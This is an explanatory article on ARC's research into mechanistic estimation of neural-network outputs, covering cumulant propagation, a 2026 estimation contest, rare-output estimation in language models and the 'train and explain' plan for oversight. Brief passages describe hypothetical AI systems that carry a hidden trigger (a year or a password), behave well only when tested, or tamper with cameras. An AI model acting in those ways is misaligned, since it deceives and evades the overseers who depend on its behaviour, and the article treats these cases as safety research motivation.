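ARC considered requiring G to verify the advice but decided against it, because some true and necessary advice has no short proof. For example, if every θ in an architecture produces an unrelated random function, someone could pick the θ whose average output is furthest from 50%. The advice can include the fact that this θ is an extreme case, and ARC thinks G should be able to rely on that fact even though G has no quick way to confirm it. Advice should normally leave out features of a network that arose by accident, but here the average is unusual because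 θ was selected for it.

To see how many runs checking could take, suppose θ has 1,000 bits and the inputs have 30 bits. The average output of a typical random function is about 0.000015 away from 0.5. The most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions is about 37 times as far away, at nearly 0.0006. Sampling reaches an error that small after roughly 775,000 runs. A mechanistic estimator without trusted advice starts from 0.5, and each run corrects its estimate for only one input. It might have to run nearly all of the billion or so inputs, about 1,400 times as many runs as sampling needs.

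That factor is roughly the length of θ, because a longer θ allows a choice from more functions and so a more extreme one. ARC concludes that a version with verifiable advice would have to multiply G's running time by the length of θ. For a network with a billion weights, G could take at least a billion times as long as sampling. ARC does not expect this to be feasible.

ARC also argues that verification is unnecessary if the advice comes from an algorithm that monitors training, since the accuracy guarantee then covers that algorithm and the estimator together. The repaired version has no such algorithm and allows advice from any source. Anyone who used an estimate based on unchecked advice would have to trust the source of that advice, which would be unwise if the source had an interest in the result.

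### Theorems and conjectures

Both versions of the principle are partly informal conjectures, but they become easy to prove if the word "mechanistic" is removed. Copying the answer then satisfies the first version, and sampling satisfies the repaired one, provided that the error is also averaged over the random draws.

The cases in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* need no advice, because they have no θ. Everything that differs between instances is in the random context c. One example is estimating what share of all directions lies on a chosen side of every one of k random planes through a point. Another is estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. The method adds one plane or clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step to keep the calculation manageable. ARC reports that its estimators roughly match or beat sampling, up to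 logarithmic factors, except for the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones, where they are further behind.

If c contains all the weights of an MLP, choosing a random question means choosing a random network. The average is then over networks, and someone again has to specify the distribution of the weights. Wu and colleagues' theorem has this form. The theorem doesn't require a general definition of "mechanistic", because it concerns a particular algorithm whose error and running time can be analysed directly.

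There are fewer results when θ is not empty. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random and serves as c, and the second layer is θ, which can take any values.

The full conjecture covers far more than neural networks. For example, θ can be any computer program, stopped after a million steps. ARC shows that an estimator for this case would yield one for every other architecture, because a program can carry out any network's calculation. Wu and colleagues say the conjecture also implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of different strategies. Unlike the repaired version, however, their statement of the conjecture requires that the estimator also receive a record of the training or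 selection that produced the weights.

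## What has been proved for networks with random weights?

For an untrained network, the distribution over weights is not in dispute, because it is the one a programmer chose for drawing the starting weights. Wu and colleagues prove their guarantee for this case, using independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n, where n is the width. This variance is standard for ReLU networks because it keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. The estimator also needs no advice because, according to ARC, a random network has no structure for advice to describe.

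Untrained networks do nothing useful, so the guarantee has no direct application. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random weights as the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice each time training adjusts the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder.

### Passing a distribution through the network

The network takes n independent standard Gaussian numbers as input. Each of its L hidden layers multiplies its input by an n×n weight matrix and applies ReLU, and a final matrix produces n outputs. The estimator receives the weights and has to return the average of each output over random inputs. Sampling sends inputs through the network one at a time, while cumulant propagation sends through a summary of the whole input distribution.

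The summary consists of cumulants, written κ. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders describe relationships among three or more quantities that the lower orders miss. For three quantities, the definition is

E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z),

with one term for each way of dividing the three into groups. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

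The algorithm chooses a maximum order K and updates the cumulants up to that order at every step. Matrix multiplication is the easy part. If z = Wa, then

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σ W_ip · W_jq · κ(a_p, a_q), summed over all p and q,

and a cumulant of order k uses k copies of W in the same way. If the incoming cumulants are right, so are the outgoing ones.

ReLU is harder because it bends the distribution. Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. These polynomials are uncorrelated with each other when z is a standard Gaussian. In that case,

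ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5·z + 0.199·(z² − 1) + …

The constant term is the average of ReLU(z), and stopping the sum early gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. The expansion also shows how a relationship between two neurons survives the ReLU. If zᵢ and zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is ρ, then

Cov(ReLU(zᵢ), ReLU(zⱼ)) = 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

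A more general formula handles means other than zero and cumulants of any order. It has infinitely many terms, and the algorithm keeps only the largest.

### A case worked by hand

With K = 1, the algorithm tracks each neuron's mean and one extra number, the average variance. Take a network with 256 inputs and 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and suppose each of those neurons simply receives a different input. (Random weights would mix the inputs, but this keeps the arithmetic short.)

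1. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. After ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.399. Its average square is 0.5, because ReLU removes half of the distribution, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
3. A neuron in the next layer adds half of these values and subtracts the other half, each multiplied by √(2/256). Its mean is 0, because the two halves cancel. Its variance is 256 × (2/256) × 0.341 = 0.682.
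4. The algorithm treats this sum as Gaussian. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.682 has an average of 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329 after ReLU.

Only step 4 is approximate. A sum of 256 independent terms is very close to Gaussian, so the estimate is within 0.1% of the true value. With two neurons in the first layer instead of 256, the same calculation would be about 17% too high. Cumulant propagation depends on sums over many neurons being close to Gaussian, which is why the results are about wide networks. With a single hidden layer, the algorithm is exact because the values entering the first ReLU are exactly Gaussian.

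### When the same neuron appears twice

In a random network of width 256, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically about 1/16. The second term of the covariance formula is then about 2% of the first, so dropping it causes little error. But a variance is the covariance of a neuron with itself, where ρ = 1. The first term gives 0.25 for the variance after ReLU, while the true value is 0.341.

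In the example above, this mistake would lower the estimate from 0.329 to 0.282. A wider network would not help, because a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width. The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

Wu and colleagues avoid it by also expanding powers of the activation function. The variance of ReLU(z) follows from the averages of ReLU(z) and ReLU(z)², and the algorithm can calculate each average exactly as an integral over one Gaussian variable. They call these statistics "power cumulants". When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that sums part of the next order, such as the total variance when K = 1. In a test without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

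### The two theorems

Both theorems fix the number of hidden layers L, require polynomial activation functions, and let the width n grow. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. For every output, the squared error averaged over random weights is at most a constant multiple of ε². The theorems differ in running time.

| Method | Running time | Extra condition |
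|---|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² | None |
| Basic cumulant propagation (first theorem) | O(n²/ε²) | None |
| Factorised cumulant propagation (second theorem) | O(n/ε²) | ε² = O(1/n²) |

The factorised version stores the higher-order cumulants in compressed form. It returns the same answers as the basic version, but for K of 3 or more it is faster by a factor of n, up to constants.

These running times come from choosing K to suit the tolerance. Each increase in K makes the squared error n times smaller and the basic algorithm n times slower. The next table shows this for a width of 1,000, in operations per layer, ignoring constant factors.

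| K | Squared error | Basic | Factorised | Sampling, same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

In every row, cumulant propagation needs far fewer operations than sampling. But a theorem about all tolerances must also cover those between the rows. For an error slightly below 10⁻⁶, K = 2 is not quite enough. With K = 3, the basic version takes about 10¹² operations, the same as sampling, while the factorised version takes about 10⁹. This is why the basic version only matches sampling in the first theorem, while the factorised version needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor of n in the second.

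ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not strictly cover the networks in the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend both proofs to general activation functions. The theorems leave constants that depend on K and L unspecified, and they don't establish how wide a network must be before cumulant propagation outperforms sampling. They also don't cover a network of fixed width as ε shrinks towards zero, where K would have to keep rising. It is an open problem whether a mechanistic method can match sampling in that case.

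### What the average over weights leaves out

The error is averaged over random weights, so a particular network can have a much larger error. In the worked example, suppose all 256 neurons in the first layer receive the same input. Their values are then always equal. The next neuron adds half of these values and subtracts the other half, so it always outputs 0, and a single run of the network would give the right answer. With K = 1 the algorithm still estimates 0.329, because it treats the neurons as uncorrelated. With K = 2 it includes covariances but keeps only the first term of the formula, and it estimates 0.170.

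Independent random weights have essentially no chance of forming this pattern, so networks with it barely affect the average in the theorems, even though they are easy to construct by hand.

For any network, the spread of the sampled outputs also shows roughly how far off their average may be. Cumulant propagation is deterministic, so rerunning it gives no such spread. Comparing its estimates for two values of K can expose a problem, as it would here, but the theorems do not turn that comparison into an error bar.

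### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC's problems about random planes, logical formulas and permanents also come with a known distribution. Each asks for the average of a product,

F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x),

where the c's are random and fixed, and x varies. In the half-space problem, F is 1 if the direction x lies on the chosen side of a random plane and 0 otherwise. The average is also the probability that all k neurons of a one-layer ReLU network are active. For two planes, the presumption of independence gives an average of ¼. If the perpendiculars to the planes, drawn towards their chosen sides, are 60° apart, the true average is ⅓.

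ARC calls its method of adding one factor at a time and then simplifying the result "deduction–projection", a description that also fits cumulant propagation. When simplifying, ARC tries to keep the features of the product so far that are likely to affect the final average once the remaining factors have been multiplied in. The distribution of the c's determines what those factors typically look like, so ARC keeps the features that overlap most with typical remaining factors and drops the rest. The largest possible error depends on the strongest dropped feature. Because the algorithm uses the distribution to choose which features to keep, it could drop the ones that matter if an adversary chose the planes.

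The method needs enough symmetry for this calculation to be fast. How well it works also depends on the distribution, and permanents are an example. The permanent of an n×n matrix is a sum of n! products, each using one entry from every row and column. If each entry is randomly +1 or −1, the products are uncorrelated. For n = 20, their average is typically about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in size, so estimating this average as zero is far more accurate than averaging a million of the products, which gives an error of about 0.001. If the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated, no such default estimate is good enough, and ARC's estimator still does worse than sampling. ARC released these results as working notes and plans a fuller paper.

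### Experiments at width 256

To test their algorithm at realistic widths, Wu and colleagues ran all versions of it on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications.

With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spaces its inputs evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so better-placed inputs do not explain the difference. At large widths, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as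 the theory predicts. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

These savings are in FLOPs, but ARC acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice because it made no serious attempt to optimise them. Most of the running time goes on minor operations that account for a small fraction of the FLOPs, and Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

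The advantage was larger for rare events. In this experiment, the last activation function output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3, which varied between networks. With K = 3 and about as many FLOPs as 5,695 runs of the network require, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, or about two in a million. Sampling would need around six million runs for that accuracy. The algorithm beat every alternative, including always guessing zero, until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

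This is encouraging for ARC's purpose, but the rare event is very simple, with a single neuron taking an unusually high value. In a wide random network that neuron's distribution is close to Gaussian, so the estimate is good if the algorithm gets the mean, the spread and a few corrections right. A failure that requires many parts of a network to act together would be a harder test.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to copy a random "teacher" network of width 16, which is called distillation. At each step they adjusted the student's weights to reduce the estimated average difference between the two networks, without running either on any input. The student learned, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. One possible reason they give is that the student's weights stop being random once training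 begins.

### Depth

Sampling is equally accurate however many layers a network has, whereas cumulant propagation passes errors from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Going from 4 to 8 hidden layers at K = 3 would therefore multiply this bound by 8. In their experiments with 8 hidden layers, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. They believe a better mechanistic algorithm could avoid this growth in error, but they do not have one.

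ARC hoped that its 2026 contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, would lead to such an algorithm. It runs the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. Their score is the mean squared error, reduced if the program uses fewer FLOPs than permitted.

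According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the contest's networks grew from 8 layers of width 256 in the warm-up round to 32 layers in Phase 1. The Phase 1 budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network, enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

Variations of sampling won Phase 1, as the organisers confirm in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). They also changed the shape of the networks for Phase 2 to make cumulant propagation more competitive. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of the stronger Phase 1 entries, which ran every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs. Its error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain Monte Carlo using the whole budget.

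Contestants also proved average-case theorems about this kind of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) summarises dozens of their write-ups with the help of a language model. In one, Kellen Heraty analyses a set of 66,048 inputs, consisting of 129 groups of perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different groups have an overlap of exactly 1/16 in absolute value. Using the theory of infinitely wide random networks, Heraty proved that no fixed set of that size or smaller, with non-negative weights on its points, could improve on this one by more than about 0.023%. Further progress would have to come from choosing inputs to suit each network, allowing negative weights, or reducing the computation each run needs.

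### Why the estimates failed at 32 layers

In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026), who appears in the census as jamesrahenry, tested ARC's published algorithm on the Phase 1 networks. With K = 2, the algorithm's mean squared error over 40 networks was 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 39 times that of his own sampling entry and 97 times that of plain Monte Carlo with the whole budget.

These ratios are not adjusted for how little computation K = 2 uses. Most of this computation is two matrix products per layer, which take about as many FLOPs as 512 runs of the network, or 0.8% of the budget. Plain Monte Carlo with 512 runs would have an error of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, slightly worse than cumulant propagation, so the two are about equally accurate at equal computation. Sampling wins the contest because it can use the other 99% of the budget to reduce its error.

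Raising K ought to do the same for cumulant propagation, but it helps little at this depth. In the census, a contest team's measurements imply that going from K = 3 to K = 4 only slightly more than halves the error, whereas (L/n)ᴷ would suggest an eightfold reduction. The same team built an alternative that reconstructs the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns instead of tracking them all. The team set its coefficients using 160 public contest networks, and such calibration is possible whenever the distribution over networks is known. This method had about half the error of K = 4 with roughly 1/200 of the compute. On the same networks, its error was still about eight times that of the best structured sampling.

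Henry looked for the source of the error by replacing parts of the calculation with their true values, which he took from very large samples.

| What the calculation was given | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary K = 2) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| True means after every layer | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| True covariances after every layer | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| True means and covariances entering the last layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

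The last row shows that ignoring the higher-order cumulants for one layer adds little error. Most of the error builds up over the 32 layers. Correcting the covariances made the result worse, so their errors must have been partly cancelling the errors in the means. Henry found that other corrections, accurate for any single layer, also made the whole chain less accurate. He got a roughly eightfold improvement only by fitting corrections to the chain's actual errors, using some sampled runs, and the result was still worse than his sampling entry.

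Phase 2 uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, so L/n falls from 1/8 to 1/64. The budget is still enough for about 65,000 runs. If the conjectured scaling holds, the error for K = 2 should fall by a factor of 64 relative to sampling, from 97 times that of full-budget Monte Carlo to about 1.5 times, and K = 2 would use only 3% of the budget. Structured sampling would still have a lower error, but a modest improvement in cumulant propagation could match it. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

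## Why do guarantees for trained networks refer to how they were trained?

Cumulant propagation works for wide random networks because the high-order cumulants it drops are small. ARC points out that specific high-order cumulants can matter much more after training.

For example, suppose four neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made their product always −1. Any three of them are independent, so every cumulant involving three or fewer of the neurons is the same as if all four were independent. The dependence first appears in the fourth-order cumulant of all four, which is −1 instead of 0. Now suppose the network does something harmful when all four outputs are +1. A method that only uses cumulants up to third order would estimate the probability of this as 1/16, when it is actually 0. If the product were always +1, the true probability would be 1/8, but the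 estimate would still be 1/16.

A layer of 256 neurons contains about 175 million groups of four. With random weights, an estimator can ignore all of them with little loss of accuracy. After training, one group may account for most of the error, and the distribution of random weights can't be used to tell which one. Naming the group takes only 32 bits, so very short advice would be enough, but someone has to know which group to name.

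### Rare outputs in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested an independence assumption on trained transformers. The task was low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in a sample.

In a talk about this work, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves well until it finds evidence that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to write fake news articles that are consistent in every detail. With a good estimator, they could instead fill in the details they are unsure of at random, such as the president's name. A tiny share of these inputs might be convincing, and the estimator would have to detect from the model's internals that the bad behaviour is possible.

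The "catastrophe" in the experiment was a much simpler event. It occurred when a model gave one chosen token the highest score among 48,262 possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton tested three models, with one, two and four layers, on strings of random tokens from eight input distributions, including Spanish words and hexadecimal digits. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution, then picked tokens that came first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually find no input where the chosen token came first.

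Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the chosen token more common, and give each success a smaller weight to compensate. The simpler method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

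Quadratic logit decomposition relies on the presumption of independence instead:

1. It runs the model on 65,536 inputs and records the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer each time.
2. It splits each record into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, in such a way that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every component with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records.
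4. Its estimate is the share of these records that would put the chosen token first. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

If both parts contribute equally to the rare output, an event of probability p needs only about 1/√p runs instead of 1/p. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is about 32,000 runs.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions.

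| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the token's score margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The decomposition beat the constant guess, but its lead shrank from 0.80 to 0.46 as the models got deeper, while the random walk's lead grew from 0.94 to 1.15. Extra runs improved the decomposition only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton blame the independence assumption, because enough runs should overcome the method's other main weakness, an unequal split between the two parts. All three models were trained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the dependence came from training.

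Results also varied widely between inputs. Some prompts followed the pattern "A for American R for Return" and ended with a random letter and "for". On these, the four-layer loss was 0.55 for the random walk and 2.39 for the decomposition. On Spanish words, the decomposition did better, with a loss of 1.77 against 2.19 for the random walk.

A weakness of importance sampling is that it has to find inputs that produce the rare output. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random. This is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for examples. Another is that training a model against an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers look for bad inputs and train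 on them.

Hilton acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had shown that the matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers. A trained model contains a lot of structure, and a mechanistic algorithm would have to find and use all of it.

### Does a better distribution help?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same models and input distributions but extrapolate differently from the last hidden layer. They fit a distribution to the layer's values that makes extreme values more likely than a Gaussian would, and draw points from it. The algorithm scores each point by how close the chosen token is to ranking first. It discards the lowest-scoring points, replaces them with copies of the others, and moves the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold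 and repeats these steps until the chosen token ranks first.

The estimate is the product of the survival rates. If half the points survive each round, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 rounds.

Whether this beats quadratic logit decomposition depends on which errors matter more. The new method had a lower loss for all three models when Parulekar and Liu used the squared error of the logarithm, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. The decomposition did better on the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer a method that errs in that direction.

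Importance sampling looked much worse in this comparison. Its estimates are often exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. When they set it to penalise both kinds of error about equally, their method came first for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition for the two-layer model.

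The new method's fitted distribution still treats the 512 coordinates as independent, after rescaling them to remove their correlations. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs to a mismatch between the fitted and actual tails. Some points in the hidden layer may also not correspond to any possible input. The true values are uncertain too, since a probability of one in a billion is based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu offer their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as guarantees.

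Neither method is mechanistic in ARC's sense, because both use samples to learn what the hidden layer looks like. They also don't use the earlier layers, which might explain a rare output.

### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC has a version of the matching sampling principle for networks that come from a known training procedure. It calls this version "train and explain":

For every architecture there is an estimator G such that

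for every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E, with a running time at most a fixed multiple of T's, such that

for every ε > 0:

- G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times
- E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[f(T(s), c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x f(T(s), c, x)]
- G is mechanistic

As before, T(s) is the weights that training produces from the random seed s. E(s) is the advice, while an E with a subscript still means an average. Because the question c is random, the explainer can't just put the answer in the advice.

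Since the explainer receives the same seed, it can repeat every step of training and build up the advice as it goes. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

The distribution over networks is now whatever T produces from a random seed. This defines which networks count as typical, but it makes the guarantee specific to T. A different optimiser or source of data gives a different T, which may need a new explainer. G comes first in the statement, so the same estimator has to work for every T. This version of the principle gives no guarantee to a company that downloads a file of weights and knows nothing about the training.

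Choosing between training runs also changes the distribution. Suppose G badly underestimates the risk in one run out of 100, and a developer trains 100 models and releases the one with the lowest estimate. There is a 63% chance that G badly underestimates the risk of at least one model, and the developer is more likely to release such a model because its estimate is too low. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to treat the whole procedure, including the final choice, as T.

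The same applies to ARC's longer-term plan, which is to train a model until its estimated risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. The training algorithm T would then depend on the estimates, and therefore on the advice, so the explainer and T would have to be designed together.

The version of the principle that doesn't mention training is the special case of this one in which T and E have unlimited computing power. T can then search all possible weights and return the ones on which G does worst. It can do this for every seed, so the average over seeds is no better than the worst case. E can search all possible advice and return whatever helps G most. So "for every T there is an E" then means "for every θ there is advice π".

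When T has limited computing power, it can't search for the worst weights, so the explainer may not need to find the best advice. ARC conjectures that for any limit on T's time or memory, an explainer with the same limit can produce adequate advice.

### A network with one trained layer

ARC has tried to prove a case of this for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. A random matrix W turns n₀ Gaussian inputs into n₁ hidden values, and a list of n₁ weights, v, combines these into one number. That number passes through a final activation function. Training changes v but leaves W at its random starting values.

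There are two problems to solve:

- **Estimation:** for every v, and with the help of advice, estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does. The error is an average over W.
- **Explanation:** when v comes from gradient descent, turn the record of its training into that advice, in time proportional to the length of the record.

The estimation problem is worst-case for the second layer, v, and average-case for the first, W. This leaves a gap, because the problem fixes v and then averages over W, while training starts from a particular W and fits v to it. Training can therefore fit v to chance features of W in a way that is impossible when v is fixed first, and a solution to the explanation problem has to account for this.

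Cumulant propagation isn't enough here, because some choices of v make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the number that enters the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. With a single input x, the polynomial might be

a·x + b·(x² − 1).

Its mean is 0, its variance is a² + 2b², and its third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. The estimator can calculate these from the coefficients a and b without running the network on any input. From enough cumulants, it can work out the average after the final activation.

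With more inputs, the coefficients of degree d fill a table with n₀ᵈ entries. The formula for each cumulant becomes an infinite sum, in which each term is a sum of products of entries from several tables. The estimator therefore has to get the tables and then add up the terms.

ARC takes the tables from the advice. They fit as long as 1/ε², the number of runs sampling would get, is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. This requires very wide networks, because with 100 inputs the table for degree 3 alone has a million entries. ARC also believes an explainer could learn the tables alongside gradient descent.

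Adding up the terms was still an unsolved problem when ARC described it in 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to add them by brute force. If the layer is large but not enormous, the estimator needs a fast way to identify terms that are too small to matter. Even a full solution would not cover deeper networks or networks in which both layers are trained.

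In a later overview, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC had no fully understood, non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice. He added that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Can anyone recover the structure from finished weights?

The explainer would be far more useful if it needed only the finished weights. ARC argues from cryptography that this can't work in general. The argument rests on obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can make sense of its code. Most cryptographers believe that one form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. ARC describes it as hiding everything about a program except its behaviour. The formal definition is weaker and requires only that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

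Even this causes trouble. Suppose one network is always harmless and another causes a disaster when it receives a secret password. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could obfuscate both so that no efficient test of the finished weights could distinguish them. But anyone who had watched the second network being built would know about the password. Similarly, if T builds a readable network and then scrambles it, an explainer that repeats T's steps can write the advice before the scrambling step.

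ARC concludes that robust oversight requires monitoring training. It also hopes that each fact can be added to the advice as the model learns it. For example, a model might learn that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the model later proposed using that chemical, the risk estimate would include the damage to the ozone layer, even if no human knew about it.

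The argument shows that no efficient analysis works on certain weights, but not that ordinary training produces such weights. There are reasons to doubt that it does. Obfuscation is a deliberate transformation, and the known methods make programs enormously larger and slower. Gradient descent adjusts a fixed number of weights to improve performance, and making them unreadable doesn't help with that. Researchers have also worked out, from the finished weights, the main algorithms of the small networks that find the largest number or do modular addition.

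But those networks are tiny, and even they contain unexplained noise. The weights of a large model could also be very hard to interpret without being obfuscated in the cryptographic sense. ARC's argument is theoretical and has not been tested on trained weights. It is most convincing when someone may have tampered with the network, and much less convincing when a developer is studying its own model.

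Watching the training doesn't guarantee success either. If T is an obfuscated program, its intermediate steps may be as unreadable as its result. The train-and-explain statement allows for this by choosing the explainer after T, so the explainer can have the unscrambled version of T built in. But the statement requires only that such an explainer exists, not that anyone can find it. With gradient descent, the code is public, so the difficulty is working out what each small change to the weights means.

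### Which facts need an explanation?

People who have worked on ARC's agenda disagree about whether an explainer could work on a real language model. One problem is that much of what such a model learns has no explanation inside the network. For example, a model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training data. They appear together because of American politics, so the explainer should treat the pattern as a brute fact. But it shouldn't treat "the model behaves well when people test it" as a brute fact, because the model might be behaving well only to pass the tests. Nobody has a rule for deciding which facts the explainer should leave unexplained.

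The explainer could also waste computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. Gravity would explain both, so a search for good explanations might try to rediscover it. This could take far more computation than the training did, and the search might run out of time before it reached anything related to deception. Ideally, the explainer would look only for connections that the model uses, but there is no definition of such connections.

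Models that use search engines, run code or talk to people raise a further difficulty, because their success depends on things outside their weights. People often explain such things by their purpose. For example, a shop has bread because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. If an AI system is supposed to guard a diamond, this kind of explanation can fail to distinguish protecting the diamond from tampering with the cameras, because "the system is good at making the cameras show a diamond" is true in both cases.

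Timing is also a problem, because developers first train a language model to predict text and only later train it for particular tasks. An explainer that works alongside the training has to start before anyone knows which behaviour will need explaining, so its early advice has to be general enough to adapt later.

The main reply is that training already involves the same choice between memorising and deriving. Gradient descent stores "Obama follows Barack" as a separate fact but covers falling apples and falling pears with a general rule, although nobody specifies which approach to use. An explainer that develops in parallel with training could follow the same division. It would then have to explain deception rather than store it as a separate fact, because a model's deception results from other things it has learned.

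Critics respond that training is easier than explaining, because training keeps whatever improves the model's performance. The explainer has to uncover deception even when doing so doesn't help explain that performance, while ignoring the many other details that don't help either.

A more modest defence is that researchers should first explain networks that carry out simple algorithms, which involve no brute facts about the world, because the hard questions would then be easier to state precisely. Its supporters have conceded, though, that any realistic use in AI safety will have to deal with facts learned from data.

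ARC's later overview describes learning about the inputs from samples as a series of bounded technical questions, on which ARC has spent very little time. Even with samples of the inputs, ARC still has to deal with the facts that training has stored in the weights. Its idea is to add each fact to the advice as the model learns it, which assumes that the explainer can recognise a new fact when it appears.

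### Generalisation bounds

An older kind of guarantee for trained networks, the generalisation bound, requires no explanation of how they work. It uses a network's error rate on its training examples to put an upper limit on its error rate on new examples from the same source. PAC-Bayes bounds are a well-known family, named after "probably approximately correct" learning and Bayesian statistics.

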